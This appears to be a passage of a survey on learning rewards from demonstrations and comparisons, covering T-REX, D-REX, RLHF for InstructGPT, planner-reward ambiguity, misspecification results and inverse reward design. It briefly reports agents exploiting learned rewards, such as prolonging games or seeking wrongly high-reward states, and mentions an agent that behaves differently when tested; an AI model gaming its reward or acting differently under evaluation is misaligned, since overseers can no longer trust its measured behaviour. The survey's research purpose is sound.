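Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which removed the need for human feedback during training. It starts with a small set of recordings of bad to mediocre play, ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward that gives higher-ranked recordings higher totals, then trains an agent on that reward. The agent can outperform every recording if whatever distinguishes mediocre play from bad also distinguishes good play from mediocre.

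For most of the Atari experiments, the researchers saved an agent at 12 points early in its training and recorded one game from each version. Twelve games give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that learns from pixels. T-REX therefore cuts out clips of 50 to 100 observations and labels the clip from the better game as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, since a weak agent can play well for a short stretch, but the clips provide many more pairs to train on. The researchers used 6,000 pairs of clips for each game except Enduro, where short clips didn't work and they compared whole games with some frames removed.

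In each pair, the clip from the better game starts no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encourages the network to give higher rewards as a game progresses. The researchers also hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't rely on them.

They then trained agents on the learned rewards for 50 million frames. The table compares these agents' scores with those of GAIL, which imitated ten recordings of the agent version that had produced the best demonstration. The last column comes from a separate check that compared the total learned reward with the true score over whole games, including games that scored much higher than any demonstration.

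| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Agreement between learned and true returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 | Good |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 | Good |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 | Good |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | Good |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 | Good |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | Weaker |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 | Weaker |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | Weaker |

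T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

The largest improvement came in Q\*bert, from one of the less accurate rewards. The agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Pong, even the best demonstration lost by six points, so the ranking included no example of winning. The learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, and the trained agent still lost on average.

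The good agreement in the other five games is better evidence than the scores because it tests the reward directly. But it covers only totals over whole games, and a reward can have roughly the right total while rising at the wrong moments. Brown and colleagues also looked for the frames with the highest and lowest learned rewards. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated frame showed all the aliens destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. In Beam Rider, the lowest-rated frame showed an enemy shot destroying the player's ship.

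The main experiments used the true scores to rank the recordings. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare pairs of videos, collecting six answers per pair. The majority answer matched the true ranking 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on these answers still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the answers were least accurate. With recordings of human novices, ranked by score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, which, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives.

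T-REX needs far fewer judgements than methods that collect them during training. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, while Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400 per game in 2018, in a system that also learned from demonstrations.

### Rankings without a judge

Sometimes nobody is available to rank the demonstrations, or they are all about equally good. For these cases, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed generating worse ones. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then records it playing with some of its actions replaced by random ones. For the Atari games, they recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, with 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of actions replaced. D-REX ranks games with less noise above games with more noise and passes the ranked games to T-REX.

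D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. A reward of 1 point for every step survived did worse than D-REX in every Atari game except Pong, so in the other games D-REX had learned to reward more than survival. In Pong, the D-REX agent lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the demonstrations won by an average of 3.7.

The ranking relies on the assumption that random actions make play worse, and it adds no new information about what the demonstrator wanted. The assumption is usually true overall, but not for every part of the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the maze player habitually bumps into the ghost at one corner. Random actions break the habit, so the collision is more common in the top-ranked recordings, and the learned reward may favour it.

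*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) adapts T-REX for game studios, which often have large archives of recorded play but no reward function. Someone ranks part of the archive, T-REX learns a reward function from the rankings, and that function assigns a reward to every step in the archive. An agent then trains on the labelled recordings without playing the game.

On 12 datasets from simulated robots, TROFI agents scored 85 on average, compared with 83 for agents trained on the true reward and 36 for agents that received the same reward at every step. Ranking 5% of the recordings, which for one robot meant ten, was often enough. The rankings in these experiments also came from the true scores.

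Sestini and colleagues also tested TROFI in a 3D city game, where it scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 using the true reward. They conclude that human rankings can replace a hand-written reward. But an agent with a constant reward scored 33.1, and plain behavioural cloning scored 33.8, so this test is weak evidence about the quality of the learned reward.

A learned reward can train an agent better than the true one. Sestini and colleagues explain that values were sometimes easier to estimate from the learned reward. In one case, they improved the results just by rescaling the true reward. An agent's success therefore depends partly on how easy a reward is to train with, as well as on how accurate it is.

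### What comparisons rule out

Comparisons can rule out some rewards that demonstrations cannot. The all-zero reward fits any demonstration, but it predicts that people will choose between any two clips at random. If people consistently prefer some clips to others, a reward that predicts their choices fits better. Learning from comparisons can also produce behaviour better than the demonstrator's, because the algorithm no longer assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal.

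If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights that would favour the rejected clip. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculate that ten random comparisons would shrink the set of possible weights by about 99.9%. They acknowledge that nobody can choose comparisons in this ideal way, and real ones often give overlapping information.

Comparisons can even reveal potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the three-square game, the original reward was 0 for moving from A to B and 1 for entering the goal, while the shaped reward was 0 for both. Suppose a judge compares a clip of each move. She prefers the clip with the goal 73% of the time under the original reward but only 50% of the time under the shaped one, so we can tell the two rewards apart from her answers.

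Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every possible move, if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the observer knows how noisy her answers are. How often she errs shows how close two clips are in value, whereas a judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which clip is better.

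Real experiments don't meet all these conditions. If the judge sees only complete games that start in the same square, shaping changes every total by the same amount, so her answers don't reveal it. If both clips always have the same length, her answers can't reveal whether the reward includes a constant bonus per step. Such a bonus is harmless in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where the agent never sees a game end. In the Atari experiments with T-REX, however, the researchers converted every learned reward to a number between 0 and 1 before training the agent. This made all rewards positive, so an agent could increase its total by prolonging the game, even if it achieved nothing else.

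More fundamentally, people may not judge clips by the rewards they contain. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading straight for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most would prefer the second.

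"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people judge clips of behaviour by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages under the optimal policy. The researchers collected human judgements in a grid world and found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better policies.

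In the three-square game, a judge who goes by regret gives exactly the answers that the shaped reward predicts. Both moves are optimal, so both have zero regret, and the judge picks each clip half the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the general case, in which people judge by regret but the algorithm treats their choices as comparisons of total reward, and so learns the advantage of each action instead of its reward. People in the Enduro experiment may have judged partly by regret, since they favoured progress towards overtaking as well as overtaking itself.

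### From clips to language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model first learned to imitate these. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

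The result was InstructGPT. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

In this setting, a prompt and an answer take the place of a clip. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), engineers usually build the reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The loss is the same as for clips.

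People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss does not constrain how scores for different prompts relate. For example, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a medical question would not change any predicted preferences. If a medical answer scores higher than a poem, that is therefore not evidence that people would find the medical answer better.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how this fails when different people want different things or when preferences are circular. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. No scores can reproduce this pattern. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the answers equal scores. If the data contains no comparisons between C and A, the fitted scores predict that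 people will prefer A to C 80% of the time, although they actually prefer C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that fitting the model always finds the closest available match to people's preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. So when the model's assumption is wrong, the learned reward depends partly on which comparisons the researchers collected.

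In RLHF, even a perfectly fitted reward model describes the preferences of the people who judge the agent's behaviour, whereas IRL, as Russell first formulated it, seeks the reward of the agent itself. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes some later systems in which another AI model makes the comparisons, so the reward reflects that model's judgements.

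T-REX explains a player's behaviour only if the player and the person ranking her games have the same goal. If she is trying to survive in the maze but the ranker cares about coins, T-REX will learn a reward for collecting coins. That reward is useful for training an agent to collect coins, but it gives the wrong explanation of her play. For the same reason, researchers can't use the reward model that trained a language model to determine what objective the language model has acquired. They have to infer the objective separately, from the language model's behaviour.

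## Telling goals apart from mistakes, 2016 onwards

An agent's behaviour depends on both its goals and how it plans to achieve them, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Most of the algorithms described so far assume that the agent is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, then infer the reward from what it does. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can reflect the agent's mistakes as well as its goals.

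At the fork in the maze game, a left turn is worth 10 and a right turn 8.1 to a player who gets a reward of 10 for each coin. If she plans well, she turns left. She also turns left if each coin is worth −10 to her and she always picks the action with the lowest expected return, because left is then worth −10 and right −8.1. Adding random mistakes doesn't separate the two explanations. A Boltzmann-rational player who likes coins turns left 87% of the time at a temperature of 1, and so does a player who dislikes coins and favours bad actions to the same degree. Recording her in other mazes doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planning leaves her behaviour unchanged in every maze.

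Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way an agent plans its planner. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit a player who always makes the best move for collecting coins:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest expected return | 10 per coin |
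| Picks the action with the lowest expected return | −10 per coin |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. The result holds even if the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the player would do in every state. Whatever policy an apprentice follows in trying to serve the player, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

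The same ambiguity can arise from ordinary differences in belief, without contrived examples such as perverse planners. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, based on the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though her goals are exactly opposite.

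### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and showed that preferring simpler pairs isn't enough to tell an agent's goals apart from its mistakes.

The shortest program that produces any pair fitting the player's behaviour can be extended to produce the last pair in the table with two short instructions. The first applies the planner to the reward, which gives her policy. The second wraps that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and adds a reward of zero. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the shortest one possible. A similar construction produces the third pair. A program for the first pair can be changed to produce the second by putting one minus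 sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner.

A sensible account of a real person probably needs a much longer program, although Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. The program has to include her biases and their sizes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The whole argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the shortest program.

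The result for reversed pairs limits the difference in length to a small number of bits, but this still allows a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about 1,000 times more probable than the other. The proof doesn't establish which pair would be more probable.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. The practical question is which assumptions to give a machine.

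### Assuming that people plan fairly well

One option is to assume that people are usually close to rational. This is plausible because it is hard to see how evolution or learning would produce a planner that reliably picks the worst action. Such a planner would have to work out the value of every action, just as a good planner does, without benefiting from it. The assumption rules out the coin-hater, and it was good enough to predict most of the taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh.

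Allowing only for random errors works less well when mistakes are systematic. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random errors can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer who decides that she overvalues immediate pleasures might infer from her late nights that she enjoys writing at night, and a machine trying to help her might then delete the draft so that she can write it again.

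### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some were short-sighted, some were too confident that their moves would succeed, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network represented the planner, and the researchers trained it in two ways:

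- **With known rewards:** the network learned from 7,000 policies whose rewards were known, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **Without known rewards:** the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent earned by pursuing the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

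| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
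| Network, adjusts without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning, assumes optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption when all the methods used a network. But the network approximated exact planning poorly. When demonstrators made no random errors, exact planning with the false assumption of optimality recovered better rewards than the learned planners did, even from biased demonstrators. When demonstrators did make random errors, exact planning with that assumption sometimes scored below 10%.

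The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without a push towards rationality, the network found combinations of planner and reward that predicted moves better than any other method, but the rewards were almost useless. Accurate predictions, even in new surroundings, are therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward is right.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner. They collected recordings from many tasks with known rewards and trained a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises the recordings of a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, a version of this method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

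It can learn from behaviour that never achieves the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the destination. On average, an agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal and one trained on the true reward closed 90%, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

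Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, the agent's expected return approaches the highest that the recordings allow. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new recordings come from the same distribution as the old ones. The method also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With another type of misleading demonstration, reducing this to 80 tasks with 100 states each cut progress on the pick-and-place task from 78% to 2%. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the agent might go, the agent sometimes found and exploited states where the learned reward was wrongly high.

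Knowing the rewards is the harder requirement to meet with real people. A researcher can pay volunteers to maximise a score, but has to assume that they care only about the score and that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. The second assumption would also fail for an agent that behaves differently when tested.

### Evidence from outside the recordings

An observer can also use other evidence about people. To learn what Alice wants, they could watch her play when she can see Bob's cards, or inspect the procedure she uses to decide. If that procedure calculates her odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she probably wants money. Psychologists have also documented many biases, and a known bias can even help reveal what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away whatever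 the rewards are, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which is larger, but an optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

This kind of evidence narrows the possibilities, but the observer has to interpret it too. Watching Alice in a second game helps only if she plays sensibly there, and inspecting her procedure helps only if its parts mean what they seem to mean. An observer who knows that a bias exists still doesn't know how strongly it affects one person on one occasion.

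### How accurate the assumption has to be

No model of human planning will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard way to calculate how much two sets of probabilities differ.

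The discouraging result holds for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings. There is always a possible human who differs from the model by as little as you like, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed this human by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the recordings, a pattern of differences unlikely to arise by chance.

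The encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between human and model

The divergence is averaged only over the states the human visits under the true reward. The data must single out one best set of parameters, and the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The second condition excludes someone who comes to prefer chocolate as the reward for chocolate rises, then goes back to vanilla as it rises further.

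The bound can be loose. For the commuter choosing between two routes, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all the reward gaps the observer considers, where p is the probability of taking route 1. If these include a gap at which she takes route 1 on 99% of trips, c is about 0.01, and the bound is 200 times the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and tried to infer the landing pad's position from the policy's behaviour. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as they made the assumed model more like this policy. This result is encouraging, though the reward had only one unknown number.

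In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allowed any reward over a finite set of states and actions, and asked which wrong assumptions are harmless if data are unlimited. Under the weaker of their two standards, an assumption is harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The stricter standard also requires the inferred reward to rank all other policies correctly.

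| The observer assumes the agent is | Optimal policies are right if the agent really | All policies rank correctly if the agent really |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fits the assumption exactly | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Is Boltzmann-rational, at any temperature |
| Maximising reward plus causal entropy | No simple condition | Does so, with any weight on entropy |

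Suppose the maze player has two choices at every junction and makes the best one 90% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1 will infer the same gap in value between the two choices, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, at every junction. The inferred reward leads to the right moves, but it makes losing a life seem no worse than missing a coin.

These guarantees require the observer to know the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In the three-square game, for example, suppose the agent gets 1 for entering the goal, where play ends, and its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer's model predicts the same behaviour for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with a factor of 0.91. The observer therefore also accepts the original reward plus shaping with a potential of 1,000 in A and zero elsewhere.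 Under this reward, the agent gets −90 for each step it stays in A and −1,000 for moving to B.

| Discount factor | Return from staying in A forever | Return from going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, as the observer assumes | −1,000 | −999.09 |
| 0.9, the real value | −900 | −999.1 |

A new agent trained on this reward with the real discount factor never leaves A, although the observer expects the agent to go to the goal, as it did in the recordings.

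Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed model is wrong. Their scale runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the three standard models of behaviour can guarantee a distance below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

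They also proved that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred goal. At a temperature of 1, a player who gets 0.001 per coin turns left at the fork 50.005% of the time, and one who loses 0.001 per coin turns left 49.995% of the time. Almost any error in the recorded frequencies could make one player look like the other. This risk is much smaller for a player with strong preferences.

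The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' assumptions ruled out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploited. Skalse and Abate considered the worst reward an algorithm might return, and an algorithm designed to return small rewards wouldn't use a potential of 1,000. They accept that restricting the possible rewards could help, provided the true reward remains among them. An observer who knows the rules and needs to infer one or two numbers is therefore much better placed than one who starts with no idea of the goal.

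### When the agent knew more than the observer

Behaviour can also look mistaken because the records leave out something the agent saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records don't include blood pressure, standard IRL may make B look better and the doctors look wrong 25% of the time, even though every decision was right.

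Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the experts to be nearly optimal. It first fits one reward to all the records and freezes it. It then adds adjustments to this fixed reward for each patient until the total explains that patient's treatment, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing, but not what it is.

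In simulated navigation tasks, the average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one choice, 1.1 when one fact determined two choices, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two choices. This is roughly what a measure of missing information should do. The researchers then applied the method to records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care:

| Information given to the method | Decisions matched by standard IRL | Decisions matched after adjustments | Size of adjustments |
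|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The better match is expected, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatment. The last column, which is more informative, shows that useful measurements reduced the adjustments by more than half, while uninformative ones made almost no difference. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things doctors noticed at the bedside, or errors and disagreements between doctors. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors were nearly optimal, so their method can't test that assumption.

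Gaps in the recordings are easier to handle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) considers drivers whose GPS signal comes and goes. Its algorithm calculates the probability of an incomplete route directly by solving systems of linear equations.

### Letting the human teach

In the methods described so far, the observed person acts without regard to the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead treats reward learning as a game between a human and a robot. The two receive the same reward, which depends on both their actions, but only the human knows its parameters. The robot has to infer them during the game.

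This gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose the maze also contains gems, which are valuable but too far away to be worth the trip. An expert playing for points ignores them, so an apprentice can't tell whether they are worth anything. A teacher might fetch one anyway, losing a few points. If the apprentice knows she is teaching, it can infer that gems matter and collect them in later mazes, where they are closer.

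Finding the best strategies for both players takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the simulated human did teach, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the human's actions as lessons.

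The main objection is that the robot still has to assume how the human chooses her actions, and teaching is more complicated than playing. The original version assumed that she is rational. Malik and colleagues' method relaxes this assumption, but the robot still needs some model of her behaviour. If she fetches a gem because she took a wrong turning, a robot that expects her to be teaching may learn the wrong goal. Cooperation also doesn't help explain the behaviour of an animal or a stranger who isn't trying to teach anyone.

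### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also make mistakes when they write rewards down. A designer usually has certain situations in mind, and the reward may lead to bad behaviour in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that produced good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she was designing for. It then works out which true rewards would have made her choice likely.

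For example, a designer writes a reward of 10 for a coin and −100 for a lost life, and tests it in mazes without water. Her reward gives water a value of zero by default. Any other value would have led to the same behaviour in those mazes, so the zero is not evidence that she thinks water is harmless. When the agent enters a flooded maze, it considers a range of possible values for water and plans cautiously, perhaps by taking a dry route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments suggest that this reduces harmful side effects and reward hacking.

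*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a reward for each one, and the method combines these rewards, treating each as a separate piece of evidence. This made the designer's job easier and improved performance.

The method's weakness is that the agent must know a lot about the designer. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method treats as known the environment she had in mind and the set of rewards she was choosing from, and assumes that her choice worked nearly as well as possible in that environment. If she picked the least bad of three ready-made rewards, but the agent believes she could have written any reward, it will treat the defects of her choice as what she wanted. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such errors, which Skalse and Abate describe as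 catastrophic in some cases.

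## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward, 2017 onwards

Now suppose that the observer makes none of these mistakes. The expert maximises reward plus causal entropy. The observer knows the expert's temperature λ, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched for long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Even then, many rewards fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that they are exactly the rewards of the form

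r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here π is the expert's policy, E is the average over next states, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

### One free number for every state

The proof starts from the expert's policy, π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), where v(s) is the value of the state, including the entropy bonus. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s). Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], rearranging gives the formula r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], so every reward that fits the policy has this form.

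Every reward of this form fits. For any v, the formula gives a reward r for which r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, taking exponentials, summing over actions, taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ gives v(s) again, because the expert's probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the expert's value function for r. That equation has only one solution, so v is that value function, and π is the optimal policy for r.

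Take the three-square game with γ = 0.9 and play ending at G. Suppose an expert with λ = 1 goes forward nine times in ten from both A and B. The observer can choose v(A) and v(B) freely:

| v(A) | v(B) | Forward from A | Stay in A | Forward from B | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 9 | 10 | −0.11 | −1.40 | 9.89 | −1.30 |
| −10 | −10 | −1.11 | −3.30 | −10.11 | −3.30 |

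The three experts behave identically, although their rewards differ. In the top row, the expert just dislikes staying. In the middle row, it gets a prize for entering the goal. In the bottom row, it is punished for entering the goal, but it enters anyway because waiting in B forever would bring a total penalty of 33.

In general, a game with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state. The policy still reveals much more than an optimal expert's choices, which show only which actions are best.

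Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward the logarithm of the policy, so an action's reward depends only on how likely the player already is to take it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to recordings by making the recorded actions as probable as possible, is equivalent to IRL restricted to rewards of this kind. Behavioural cloning is therefore a form of IRL that fixes v arbitrarily in advance. Their paper also extends the results on identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would determine a unique reward, from finite problems to ones with infinitely many states and actions.

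### When a button changes its effect

The terms with v resemble potential shaping with Φ = −v, which preserves the best policy in every environment, but the formula assigns each action a reward using an average over the next states in the environment where the observer watched the expert. That average becomes wrong if the action starts to lead somewhere else, which is why the shaped reward, recorded by button, failed when the designer of the three-square game swapped the buttons.

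The same thing happens if a new version swaps the effects of the two buttons in B only, so that pressing "forward" there leaves the agent where it is and pressing "stay" takes it to the goal:

| Reward | Press "forward" in B forever | Press "stay" in B once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering G | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward, recorded by button | 0 | −0.1 |

An agent with the shaped reward now goes from A to B and stays there forever, while an agent rewarded for entering the goal finishes the game.

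Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. An agent's choices reveal only an action's average reward over its possible results. For example, a bridge may be open half the time. One reward function gives a driver who tries it 4 if it is open and −4 if it is closed, and another gives −100 if it is open and 100 if it is closed. Both average 0, so they predict the same driving. If the city repairs the bridge so that it is always open, trying it is worth 4 under the first reward function and −100 under the second.

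They showed that this can happen in any environment. For any old and new transition probabilities, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives every action whose results have changed any average reward you choose. The theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend only on the state and action, because these can't vary with the result. But the example of the swapped buttons shows that such rewards can fail too.

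### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what the observer still wouldn't know after collecting unlimited evidence of various kinds:

| Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert's policy, including every equally good action | A value for each state, and how bad each mistake would be |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising expert | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
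| Recordings of such an expert | The same, plus the rewards of moves that no recording could reach |
| The exact total reward of every complete game | Shaping that is zero in the starting states, and the rewards of unreachable moves |
| Choices between gambles on complete games | Shaping that is equal in all starting states, the scale, and the rewards of unreachable moves |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale and, in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards |

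Nearly all of this evidence is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. For example, a judge who prefers an open bridge to the safe road, and the safe road to a closed bridge, hasn't revealed whether to try a bridge that is open half the time.

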